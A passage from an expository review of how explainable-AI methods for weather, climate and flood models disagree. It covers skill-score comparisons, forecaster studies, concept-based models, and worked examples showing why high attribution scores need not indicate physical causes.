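*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete comparison of these tests in climate science. It used 40 simulations from one climate model, each with a 13,680-cell map of average temperature for every year from 1920 to 2080. Two networks, one simple and fully connected and the other convolutional, predicted which decade each map came from, which is possible because the planet warms over the period. The networks were about equally accurate.

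The researchers compared four sensitivity methods with several attribution methods. The sensitivity methods were plain gradients, Smooth Gradient, NoiseGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the network) and FusionGrad (which alters both the network and the input). The attribution methods were Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP and versions of LRP. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP used a baseline of zero, which here means average temperatures everywhere.

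The methods could even give the same area opposite signs. For a map of the year 2068, Deep SHAP and LRP did this in some areas, including in the North Atlantic, where a patch of cooling is a recognised feature of climate change.

The tests use different scales, so Bommer and colleagues converted each result $q$ into a skill score relative to the result $q_r$ of a random explanation:

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{q}{q_r}\ \text{ if 0 is perfect},\qquad \text{skill} = \frac{q-q_r}{1-q_r}\ \text{ if 1 is perfect}$$

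A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than a random explanation, and a negative score is worse. On a test where 0 is perfect, if a random explanation gets 0.8 and a method gets 0.32, the method's skill score is 0.6. The researchers applied two tests for each of five properties to the fully connected network and averaged the results over 50 maps that the network had dated correctly.

| Property | Skill | Methods that did best |
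|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 | All similar |
| Faithfulness | 0.6 at most; below zero for sensitivity methods on one test | Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP epsilon rule with $\varepsilon$ set to zero |
| Complexity | Low on entropy; up to 0.47 on a second test | Attribution methods, on the second test |
| Localisation | Low for all | LRP alpha1-beta0 rule |
| Randomisation, altered weights | 0.58 to 0.99 | Sensitivity methods |
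| Randomisation, different decade | 0.1 to 0.58 | FusionGrad |

Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP did well on robustness and faithfulness but less well on randomisation. The sensitivity methods were equally robust and responded more strongly to altered weights, but they did worse on faithfulness and complexity. The alpha1-beta0 rule performed worst on both randomisation tests.

The high robustness scores are less informative than they seem, because the researchers designed the random explanations to violate each property as badly as possible, and almost any consistent method would do better.

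The faithfulness tests also favor attribution methods, because the tests replaced cells and measured the change in the prediction, which is close to what an attribution score describes. In the earlier example of the investor, saliency correctly ranks the second investment highest, but it would score poorly on a deletion test, because removing the first investment reduces the final capital far more. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that this puts sensitivity methods at a disadvantage, so the low scores of these methods don't show that gradients misdescribe the network.

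Some other low scores reflect the task more than the methods. Temperatures rise gradually, so neighbouring decades look alike and should have similar explanations, which lowers the scores on the different-decade test. For localisation, the researchers marked the North Atlantic, but they suggest this region may have been the wrong size or in the wrong place.

They then ran one test per property on both networks. Faithfulness and randomisation scores were similar for the two, but robustness, complexity and localisation scores depended on the type of network. The alpha1-beta0 rule had the best localisation score on the fully connected network and the second worst on the convolutional one. The LRP composite rule, which they used only on the convolutional network, was the most robust method there but was less faithful. It had come closest to the known answer in the earlier experiment with circles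 and squares, so a method that does well on one task may do poorly on another.

Bommer and colleagues recommend deciding which properties matter for the task, then calculating skill scores and choosing the method that scores best on those properties. For the fully connected network, they chose LRP with $\varepsilon$ set to zero and concluded from its map for 2068 that the network relied heavily on the cooling patch in the North Atlantic. They advise adding a sensitivity method such as Smooth Gradient for a more complete explanation.

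Choosing a method by its scores is better than choosing by popularity, but the scores can't settle the conflict over the 2068 map. They are averages over 50 maps, and the method with the best average can still be wrong about a particular one. Even the highest faithfulness skill was only 0.6. The networks assigned dates to maps of annual averages, so the study doesn't show which method would do best on a storm or a heatwave.

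### Arctic sea ice and known physics

Researchers can also informally check explanations against each other and against established physics. Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2025) for a convolutional network that predicts how Arctic sea ice moves each day. Its inputs were that day's wind and the previous day's ice motion and ice concentration, on a 25 km grid. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with observations, compared with 0.78 for a linear regression.

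Researchers compared three explanations of a neural network with the share of variance that each input explained in a regression. The explanations were layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), permutation importance and the effect of slightly changing one input at one location. They ran LRP for single locations and averaged its maps over 219 locations to summarize the whole Arctic.

Every method ranked wind first when its scores were averaged over the map. This fits a 1982 finding that local wind explains up to 70% of the variability in ice motion over short periods. Hoffman and colleagues treat the agreement as support for using LRP in this way.

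The methods differed on where the wind mattered most. In the regression, wind was most important in the central Arctic, while its permutation importance was higher near the coasts. With LRP, the importance of wind was fairly even across locations, and at most of them it was lower than that of the previous day's ice motion. Only the regression matches earlier research, which found that the link between wind and ice motion weakens near the coasts. The researchers suggest several reasons for the differences, including correlated inputs and the network's use of nonlinear relationships.

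The methods agree on which kind of input ranks first, but this is a modest result when there are only three kinds. Someone deciding where to measure the wind would need the methods' maps, which conflict. Known physics can't fully settle which map is right, because the network may have learned a relationship that differs from the physical one.

The researchers tested one surprising result more directly. LRP had indicated that wind over land helped predict ice motion offshore, so they changed the wind at the sites of six land-based research stations and reran the network. Its predictions for offshore ice changed, and the changes covered the largest area for the stations closest to the ice. This is good evidence that the network uses wind over land, but it doesn't show that this wind moves the ice. Winds are similar over large distances, so the wind on land may simply indicate the wind at sea.

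### Scoring the scores

The tests often rank explanation methods differently, which suggests that they do not measure the same underlying quality. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness tests were only weakly correlated, and the method ranked highest by one test was often ranked lowest by another. Some results also depended strongly on settings that the tests' developers had not documented. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) likewise finds that ROAR, deletion, insertion and a related test called ROAD usually rank methods differently.

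Worse, nonsensical explanations can score well. The survey describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd explanation that outperformed leading methods on existing tests. For example, a test might keep only the part of the input that a map highlights and check whether the prediction stays the same. A map that highlights almost everything would pass, although it explains nothing.

More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Saifullah and colleagues applied 17 tests to 13 explanation methods, using four models and eight sets of documents. Several of the faithfulness tests agreed moderately or strongly with each other, as did several of the complexity tests. The researchers judged two tests, Monotonicity and Infidelity, to be unreliable. Occlusion scored highest for faithfulness overall, perhaps partly because many faithfulness tests, like occlusion itself, replace inputs and record the change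 in the output. Agreement between such tests is weaker evidence than it looks if they all feed the model similar unrealistic inputs.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several kinds of test and reporting where their results differ. This is sensible, though most of the tests could share the same fault. *XAI-Units* is right to describe the results as only a rough indication of how methods compare, because without a known answer the method that scores best on a test could still be a bad one.

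A forecaster also cannot assume that a more accurate model has better explanations. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, SHAP and a deletion method on 32 datasets for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They compared cases that every model predicted correctly with cases that every model got wrong. The quality of the explanations did not always follow the accuracy of the predictions, and seemed to depend mainly on the dataset.

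A flood service would therefore have to run the tests on its own model, using data from floods. On most quiet days, replacing either of the model's inputs with its ordinary value leaves the predicted runoff at zero, so a deletion test gives every ranking the same score. A test set made up mostly of such days would be almost no help in deciding which explanation to trust during a flood.

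## What practitioners do when explanations conflict

Scoring tests rarely show which of two explanations to believe, so practitioners need another way to choose. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) were the first to study how practitioners make this choice, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists, compared six explanation methods on four datasets, and ran an online study in which people had to choose between conflicting explanations.

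### Data scientists and their rules of thumb

The 25 interviewees worked for technology and financial companies in the United States and regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two (88%) almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the results disagreed. All but one said that scores are not comparable across methods, but they still expected the methods to give consistent explanations. Of the interviewees, 84% counted it as a disagreement if the top inputs differed, 76% if the signs differed and 72% if the order of the top inputs differed.

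Saliency and attribution scores can rank inputs differently and both be correct, as in the example of the investor. The comparison of methods suggests that much of the disagreement is of this kind. On a network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed closely with Smooth Gradient, and Input×Gradient agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the first two methods agreed poorly with the last two. This is roughly the divide between sensitivity and attribution that Higgs and colleagues later found with the Lorenz equations.

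Disagreement also tended to grow with the number of inputs. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches of the image, while Integrated Gradients and Smooth Gradient had one of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel. These comparisons used different methods, so patch size can't explain the whole gap, but single grid cells on a weather map are probably more like pixels than patches.

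The online study had 25 participants (24 according to the paper's introduction), about half from universities and half from companies. Each saw five pairs of explanations of the network's predictions about defendants, and in 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they chose SHAP 67% of the time and Input×Gradient 7% of the time. A third of their reasons were about a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and about another third were about how well the explanation fit their own intuition. Most of the rest were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for data in tables. None of these reasons involves testing whether the explanation describes the network correctly.

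The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no way to decide. It comes from a later question about the participants' own work, which applied to only 14 people. Twelve of them make up the 86%: seven had personal rules, such as using whichever method was easiest to implement, and five described no way of resolving a conflict. The other two said they would measure something like faithfulness. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%.

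These numbers show that conflicts occur in practice and that experienced users had no standard way to deal with them. They don't measure how common either problem is among forecasters, who were not sampled and who know far more about the system their models predict. That knowledge may not help forecasters much in choosing between conflicting explanations, though. In Flora and colleagues' tornado model, different methods ranked three different inputs first, and a meteorologist's intuition could have supported any of them.

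### What forecasters ask for

Forecasters also find out within hours or days whether a prediction was right, and they rely heavily on the record of past predictions. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service. Each reviewed one of two experimental AI products, either one that predicts severe hail or one that predicts whether a storm will be a rotating supercell, part of a line of storms, or disorganised.

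Before their interviews, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information as essential, useful or unnecessary. At least half thought it essential to know how accurate a product's past forecasts were, how it fails and what its inputs are, both when learning the product and when using it. Fewer than half rated rankings of inputs or attribution heatmaps as essential in either setting. In the interviews, statistics on past accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters.

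Some forecasters wanted the kind of information that explanation methods offer. One noticed a predicted supercell in an unexpected place and wanted to check which inputs might have produced it. The hail product's list of inputs did not persuade some of its reviewers because they still did not know how sensitive the model was to each one, which a saliency map could show. But another forecaster wanted to use training before the storm season, rather than the day of a severe event, to learn how the model derives its probabilities. If two explanation methods disagree, there is time before the season to rerun or retrain the model and find out why.

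*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* describes a survey at a US forecasting experiment in 2021, in which participants judged machine-learning products much as they judged other guidance. In *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) asked more than 25 forecasters what "explainable" meant to them. According to the preliminary results, forecasters thought mainly about their own experience with a product and whether they could use it when talking to colleagues and emergency managers. AI researchers tend to use the word for technical properties of the model.

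Emergency managers may respond more strongly to explanations. In an experiment with 48 emergency managers and wildfire specialists, Alper found that SHAP explanations of predicted fire spread raised trust by an average of 27.4% and cut decision time by 18.6%. Trust fell once explanations became too complex. Higher trust and faster decisions help if the explanation is right, but a wrong explanation that looked convincing could have the same effects.

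None of these studies reports what people do when two explanations of the same forecast conflict. The evidence on what people do still comes from data scientists. Research with forecasters mainly shows how much they would care about such a conflict.

### Starting from the forecaster's question

One way to avoid some conflicts is to decide what the user wants to know before choosing a method. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, did this for a network that uses radar images to predict rain over Korea up to six hours ahead. In a year of meetings with the national meteorological institute, three questions emerged:

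- How well does the model perform in this type of rain?
- What in the radar images led to this forecast?
- How confident should one be in the forecast at each location?

Only the second question needs an attribution method. For the first, the researchers reported the model's past performance in each of five types of rain, such as monsoon fronts and isolated thunderstorms. For the third, they adjusted the model's confidence to match how often it was right. In six-hour forecasts, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.32 to 0.003.

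For the second question, they ran a deletion test on several attribution methods and chose Integrated Gradients, which did best. The resulting maps were sometimes hard to read, even for experts. In one monsoon case, the highest scores lay along the edge of the radar's coverage, probably because the storm was moving in from beyond its range.

Four forecasters at Korea's weather agency then tried three versions of the system. They trusted the predictions more with explanations than without. However, they found the attribution maps hard to understand and thought they probably wouldn't use them, because they often have to decide quickly. They had similar doubts about using the confidence display. Four people are too few to generalise from, but their reason is consistent with what the American forecasters said about time.

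Starting from the question seems the best first step, because it removes the harmless conflicts between methods that measure different things. Methods that answer the same question can still conflict. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both answer the Korean forecasters' second question, so the researchers had to rely on a deletion test, which can favour methods that resemble it.

### Averaging explanations and training for agreement

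Another response is to combine several explanations into one. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, mention earlier work that used the differences between methods to build new scores that were more stable and agreed better on how pairs of inputs rank. Averaging is useful when the differences come from random sampling, since the errors partly cancel out. It is harder to defend when the methods measure different things. In the flood example, saliency gives 1 mm of runoff per millimetre of rain, while Integrated Gradients attributes 34.3 mm of runoff to rain compared with an ordinary day. The average of a rate and an amount has no meaning, and averaging ranks instead would hide this problem without solving it.

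Schwarzschild and colleagues instead changed the model. They trained networks to make accurate predictions and, at the same time, to have explanations that agree:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Training minimizes $L$. The first term measures the network's prediction errors, and the second measures how poorly two explanations of each prediction correlate, in both scores and rankings. The number $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. The two explanations were the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

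The method worked on all three datasets tested, which covered bank marketing, house prices and electricity. On the housing data, the share of input pairs that the two explanation methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between explanation methods not used in training, such as Smooth Gradient and LIME, from 56% to 79%. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

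But agreement produced this way is weak evidence that an explanation is right. As Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, training can easily satisfy the second term by making the network more nearly linear. If the network's slope never changes, the gradient at the actual input equals the average gradient that Integrated Gradients uses. The methods then agree because the network has become simpler, although the world it predicts may not be simple.

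A linear flood model would give consistent explanations, but it would lose the threshold that makes floods different from ordinary days. Suppose the model gives equal weight to rain and soil water, predicts no runoff when both are zero, and correctly predicts 40 mm of runoff on the day of the flood, when rain and soil water total 140 mm. It must then add 2/7 mm of runoff for every millimetre of water. On the ordinary day, with 20 mm of rain and 50 mm of water in the soil, it would predict 20 mm of runoff when there is none.

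Real training would not go that far, because the accuracy term discourages it. But average accuracy offers limited protection for rare events. Fog formed in only 4% of FogNet's test cases, so losing two percentage points of accuracy could mean missing half the fog. Anyone who trains a forecast model this way should therefore check its skill on the extremes separately. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, and they recommend it as a sanity check.

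### Showing the methods side by side

Forecast developers can also leave the disagreement visible. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays explanations of Aurora, a global AI weather model, on an interactive map. The tool offers four explanation methods, including saliency, Integrated Gradients and RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records how the forecast changes. Users can switch between methods, heights and forecast times, and overlay the actual temperature, humidity or wind.

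In a worked example, an analyst asks why Aurora predicted a certain humidity over Zurich, at about 1,500 metres above sea level, in July 2024. Integrated Gradients gives a positive score to the temperature southeast of the city and a negative score to a region near Lyon. RISE highlights similar regions. Because RISE does not use gradients or a path from a baseline, this agreement makes it less likely that the baseline produced the pattern. For longer forecasts, the highest scores move to western France and northern Spain, and the wind map shows air flowing from there towards Zurich.

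Koprolin and colleagues warn that such visual agreement is not enough to establish a physical mechanism. When they checked the calculations, the Integrated Gradients scores summed to within about 1% of the correct total in most cases, and randomising the model's weights removed the learned patterns from the maps.

The tool's main advantage is that analysts have to specify which output to explain and can quickly see whether the explanation changes with the method. That would expose many of the hidden choices behind conflicting explanations. But the methods agreed in the example, and the tool has no rule for what to do when they disagree. Koprolin and colleagues have not yet tested it with weather or climate scientists. A forecaster with four maps on the screen might also reach the limit on complexity that Alper found.

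### Concepts in place of inputs

Meteorologists and hydrologists usually explain an event with concepts such as heavy rain on saturated ground or late snowmelt, and rarely by assigning a share of it to each of hundreds of numbers. Some researchers now explain AI predictions with such concepts too.

*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, developed with Korean forecasters because the usual explanations were so hard to follow. For each rain forecast, the system finds three past cases that the network represents similarly and labels each with likely mechanisms, such as a stationary front or a sea breeze. The labels come from forecasters' reports, and separate classifiers predict these labels from the network's internal values with about 77% accuracy.

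A familiar label can still be wrong. Melting snow, for example, can produce a band of strong radar echoes that looks like heavy rain, and the classifiers labelled examples of this measurement error as convection with nearly 100% certainty. The system also uses only radar data, which record rain after it has formed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't address mechanisms that depend on other variables.

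For floods, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, went further by building a second model that predicts flow from concepts alone. They began with a conventional neural network trained on 5,203 river basins around the world. They calculated SHAP scores for its predictions on the 10% of days with the highest flow, and grouped days with similar scores into six clusters. They gave the clusters provisional names, including "delayed snowmelt", "wet-soil storms" and "convective flash flood", and a hydrologist on the team checked the names against samples of the data.

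The new model estimates how likely it is that each concept applies, and combines the probabilities in a simple sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} W_k(\text{basin})\,p_k + b(\text{basin})$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of concept $k$, $W_k$ is how much that concept adds to the flow in a basin, and $b$ is a constant for the basin. The weights depend on basin features such as slope and soil, because the same storm produces more runoff from steep rock than from flat sand.

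Using a joint concept such as "wet-soil storms" instead of separate scores for rain and soil avoids having to divide the runoff between the two. When a flood needs both, no division is uniquely correct.

The conflict between methods remains, however. The concepts come from SHAP scores, so they depend on SHAP's baseline and its treatment of correlated inputs, and another attribution method might have produced different clusters. The new model's accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers summarised the scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions scored 0.70 in the median basin, but only 0.24 with a cruder summary.

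The 0.70 score measures how well the concept model imitates the original network, which scored about 0.60 against observed flows. If the network makes a systematic error, the concept model may give a plausible reason for the error. Levinkopf and colleagues call this "interpretable misinformation" and recommend showing each explanation together with the model's past errors. They leave tests with flood managers to future work.

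### Whether explanations should create trust

Researchers also disagree about what explanations can achieve. In *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience* (Nature Geoscience, 2025), Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues argue that explanation methods can build trust in AI results and encourage wider use of AI. They worry that people facing a natural hazard may reject a skilful model because they don't understand how it works. Explanations did raise trust in the studies by Alper and by Kim and colleagues, which gives Dramsch and colleagues' argument some support.

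O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, agree that the methods are useful but want a firmer basis for trust. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding is knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, which post hoc explanations can provide. Component-level understanding is being able to trace a success or failure to a particular part of the model.

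Climate scientists already look for faults in physics-based models by replacing parts of them. When a leading US climate model became unstable in simulations of the last ice age, researchers put back an older version of the part that represents tiny cloud particles. The model then behaved as expected, which identified the faulty part in a way that a map of important inputs could not have. The researchers found and corrected an error in the particle concentrations.

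Neural networks can have meaningful parts too. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe work by Beucler and colleagues on three networks that imitate convection in the atmosphere. One had layers that forced it to conserve energy and water, another was only penalized during training for violating these laws, and the third had neither constraint. The third network did best in a climate like the one in its training data, but the other two outperformed it in a climate 4°C warmer. The layers were therefore not essential for good performance in the warmer climate. But the researchers knew that these layers enforced the laws, so they could link the improvement in the network's heating predictions to them.

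The case for component-level understanding is strongest for unprecedented events. The forecasters Cains and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on instrumental understanding, which works well for a product with a long record. No such record exists for a flood larger than any in the data, and an explanation derived from the model's inputs and outputs can be faithful to the model even when the model is wrong. Knowing that a network must conserve water would at least rule out some kinds of failure.

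It would not settle most of the conflicts practitioners face now. Forecasting centres already run large networks whose individual layers have no physical meaning, and O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that important behaviour often comes from interactions between several components. Even in a network that conserves water exactly, a forecaster who asks whether rain or wet soil contributed more to today's flood warning would still need an attribution method and have to choose a baseline.

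## Why an important input need not be a cause

Even if every explanation method agreed that wet soil contributed most to a flood warning, a planner couldn't conclude that drier soil would have prevented the flood. The methods all describe the same model, so their agreement adds no evidence about the world beyond what the model provides. A heatwave model with a single input shows how much an input's importance to a model can differ from its role in causing the event.

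### Dry soil under a blocking high

A blocking high is an area of high pressure that stays in place for days or weeks and keeps rain away. In summer it heats the air directly, through sunshine and sinking air, and it also dries the soil. The dry soil then warms the air further, because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water.

Let $Z$ be the strength of the high, $D$ the dryness of the soil and $T$ the air temperature in degrees, all measured as departures from their averages. Suppose that

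$$D = Z + \text{noise},\qquad T = 2Z + 0.5D$$

where $Z$ has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and both are independent and normally distributed. One unit of extra dryness therefore heats the air by half a degree.

A researcher who has no pressure data trains a linear model to predict temperature from soil dryness alone. The best slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of dryness:

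$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,D)}{\operatorname{Var}(D)} = \frac{2\times 1 + 0.5\times 1.25}{1.25} = 2.1$$

Only 0.5 of this slope is the effect of the soil. The other 1.6 arises because dry soil is a sign of a blocking high. On average, the high's strength is 0.8 times the dryness, and each unit of strength adds 2 degrees.

When $D$ is 2, the model predicts 4.2 degrees above average. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LRP all attribute the full 4.2 degrees to dry soil, compared with average soil. They agree because the model is linear and has only one input. But if someone dried the soil by 2 units without changing the weather, the air would warm by only 1.0 degree. A city that irrigated the surrounding land to undo this dryness would therefore remove 1.0 degree of heat, not 4.2.

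The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The model explains 87% of the variance in temperature. The explanation is faithful to the model, since setting $D$ to zero in the model lowers the prediction by 4.2. More data would only bring the estimated slope closer to 2.1, and retraining the model 25 times would produce explanations that agreed.

The same problem occurs outside weather forecasting. The Chemical Engineer's *Demystifying and Debunking ML Part 4* describes a model of a chemical reactor for which three importance methods all ranked one impurity highly. The impurity enters with the raw material, but the reaction also produces it, so it could be speeding up the reaction or accumulating because the reaction is running fast. A further experiment would be needed to determine which.

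### How a non-cause gets a high score

The blocking high is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. Measuring it solves the problem in this example. A model that receives both pressure and dryness learns the true formula, and an attribution method that measures direct effects then attributes 1.0 degree to the soil. But a real heatwave has many possible confounders, and researchers can only include the ones that someone has measured.

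A stand-in variable has no effect on the outcome but carries information about something that does. If dry soil didn't heat the air, so that $T = 2Z$, the model would still learn a slope of 1.6 and attribute 3.2 degrees to the soil. Wildfire models could easily contain such inputs. Suppose people start most of the fires in a region, and the model receives satellite images of lights at night. The lights may get a high score because they show where people live, but switching them off would not prevent fires.

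Intermediate steps can lead to the opposite error, in which a real cause gets no credit. Suppose a warm spell melts snow and the meltwater floods a river. Each degree above normal produces 4 mm of meltwater on average, and each millimetre adds 10 cubic metres per second to the river's flow. A spell 5 degrees warmer than normal produces 26 mm, which is 6 mm more than the average for that temperature. A model that receives both temperature and meltwater can predict the extra 260 cubic metres per second from the meltwater alone. Marginal Shapley values then assign all 260 to meltwater and none to the warm spell, although about 200 of the 260 would not have occurred without the warm spell.

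The last error comes from selecting cases by their outcome. In the flood model, where the ground holds 100 mm of water, suppose rainfall is either 50 or 90 mm and the soil already contains either 20 or 60 mm. If all four combinations are equally common, soil moisture and rainfall are unrelated. Every combination except light rain on dry soil produces a flood. In an archive of floods only, dry soil therefore always occurs with 90 mm of rain, while wet soil occurs with 70 mm on average. If a researcher uses this archive to train a model that estimates rainfall where gauges failed, an attribution method will show dry soil adding 20 mm of rain compared with wet soil.

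Statisticians call the flood in this example a collider, meaning a shared effect of two causes. Studies of extremes are especially prone to this error because many begin by collecting the extreme cases. For instance, Vu and colleagues averaged their wildfire explanations over correctly predicted fires only. The individual scores may still describe the network accurately, but a pattern across those fires may result from how the fires were selected.

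### When changing an input does reveal a cause

Many explanation methods change an input and record what happens to the prediction, which looks like an experiment. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when the result also holds in the world. They consider an input $X_i$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), and switch it while leaving the other inputs, $x'$, as they are. The average change in the predicted probability of an outcome $y$ is

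$$\mathrm{AMIE}(X_i) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y \mid X_i = 1, x') - P(y \mid X_i = 0, x')\bigr]$$

They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

- The inputs include every relevant variable.
- No input is an effect of the outcome.
- The model has learned the probabilities in the data exactly.
- The statistical relationships in the data match the causal ones, with no effects that happen to cancel out.

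A forecaster can often check the second condition, because it only requires knowing that each input comes before the outcome. Cheng and colleagues point out that this takes much less knowledge than drawing a full causal diagram, which also specifies how the inputs affect one another. The first condition fails in the soil example. The third is also doubtful for weather maps, because switching a single grid cell creates an off-manifold input, for which the data contain no probability to learn.

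The theorem identifies only direct causes. In the snowmelt example, the warm spell would correctly get a value of zero because it acts only through the meltwater.

Cheng and colleagues also examine cases where some direct causes are missing from the data. A measured effect of a missing cause may serve as a proxy for it, as soil dryness does for the blocking high. They consider a proxy acceptable when the aim is to judge whether a model relies on sensible information. That seems reasonable for a developer, but the irrigating city needs to know whether the soil itself matters.

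Other inputs can get nonzero values without being causes or proxies. Checking whether each input is itself associated with the outcome removes some of them, such as the wave reading that a model subtracts from a disturbed river gauge, which has no association with floods. The false causes that this test misses were rare in the researchers' experiments, but those experiments used partly artificial data, so they are weak evidence that such causes are also rare in atmospheric data.

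### Changing Aurora and changing the air

The difference between intervening in a model and intervening in the world is clearest when researchers intervene in a model on a large scale. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the weather model Aurora that forecasts air pollution. This version was trained on data from CAMS, a European service that forecasts air quality with a physics- and chemistry-based model. In an earlier evaluation, it matched or outperformed CAMS on 76% of the forecast targets without being given any chemical equations.

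The researchers added nitrogen oxides, gases that engines and fires emit, to Aurora's starting conditions everywhere on Earth and at every height. They repeated this for a year of forecasts and checked how the predicted ozone changed. One of these gases, nitric oxide, quickly destroys ozone, so ozone should fall in many places. With an extra 5 parts per billion, the 12-hour forecasts had less ozone in 89% of surface grid cells, and the median was 6.1 parts per billion lower. Aurora had evidently learned something that resembles the chemistry.

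But in some places the forecast ozone concentration was below zero, which is impossible. After 72 hours, the median had moved to 0.5 parts per billion above the unaltered forecast. Hu and colleagues can't say whether this reversal reflects chemistry or Aurora treated the added gas as a sign of continuing emissions.

Another test added nitrogen oxides only above Beijing. The forecast for twelve hours later showed less ozone over India and southern Russia, and large changes in nitrogen dioxide across East Asia and India. Nitrogen dioxide should stay close to its source, so the change over India is hard to explain physically.

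A smaller addition, 0.5 parts per billion, raised the ozone Aurora predicted in parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia. This could be correct, because forests there emit organic compounds that can change the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone. But Aurora doesn't receive or predict those compounds. It may have learned that ozone behaves differently in these locations, in which case it is using location as a proxy for the chemistry, and its forecast would go wrong if the forests disappeared.

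Aurora also did poorly with an extreme event, the wildfires that burned about 25,600 hectares in Galicia, in northwestern Spain, in July 2022. The starting conditions contained the plume of carbon monoxide, and in CAMS it moved north over the next two days. Aurora smoothed out much of it within 24 hours. Its forecasts for fires in Alaska and central Russia had the same fault. Aurora receives no information about continuing fire emissions, so it has no direct way to replenish a plume.

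Hu and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks, to break the model's internal activity into simpler components. They removed the ten most prominent components one at a time. Removing the top one changed surface ozone by an average of 0.84 parts per billion, and by as much as 24 in a single grid cell, which shows that the component helps cause the forecast. But removing it changed several pollutants at once, and the map of ozone changes had sharp edges along coastlines and bands over the ocean that looked more like weather than chemistry. Another component was active almost entirely along a single line of latitude, which suggests a quirk of the model's design.

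"Causal", like "attribution", has two meanings here. Because the researchers changed the model and observed the result, these experiments are strong evidence about what causes Aurora's output, but they are weak evidence about what causes ozone. Methods that only score inputs reveal even less about processes. Hu and colleagues cite Silva and Keller's *Limitations of XAI Methods for Process-Level Understanding in the Atmospheric Sciences* (2024) in arguing that such scores can show which parts of the atmosphere a forecast is sensitive to, but not whether the model represents the chemical processes that connect them.

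### Shapley values with a causal diagram

One proposed repair is to tell the explanation method how the inputs affect each other. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the usual Shapley formula but change how it fills in the unknown inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression but applied "do" to the numbers that enter the software, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. Heskes and colleagues applied it to the real-world quantities. If a stronger high-pressure system dries the soil, setting the high's strength also changes the expected dryness, so the importance assigned to the high includes heat that reaches the air through the soil.

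Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use causal knowledge to average only over orders of the inputs in which causes come before their effects. The first cause in a chain therefore gets all the credit for what follows from it.

Suppose the heatwave model receives both inputs and has learned the true formula, and the high has a strength of 1.6 on the day when $D$ is 2. The methods then divide the same 4.2 degrees as follows.

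| Shapley version | Assumed relation between the inputs | Blocking high | Dry soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None needed | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Conditional | None needed | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Causal | The high dries the soil | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Asymmetric | The high dries the soil | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Causal | Dry soil strengthens the high | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Asymmetric | Dry soil strengthens the high | 0 | 4.2 |

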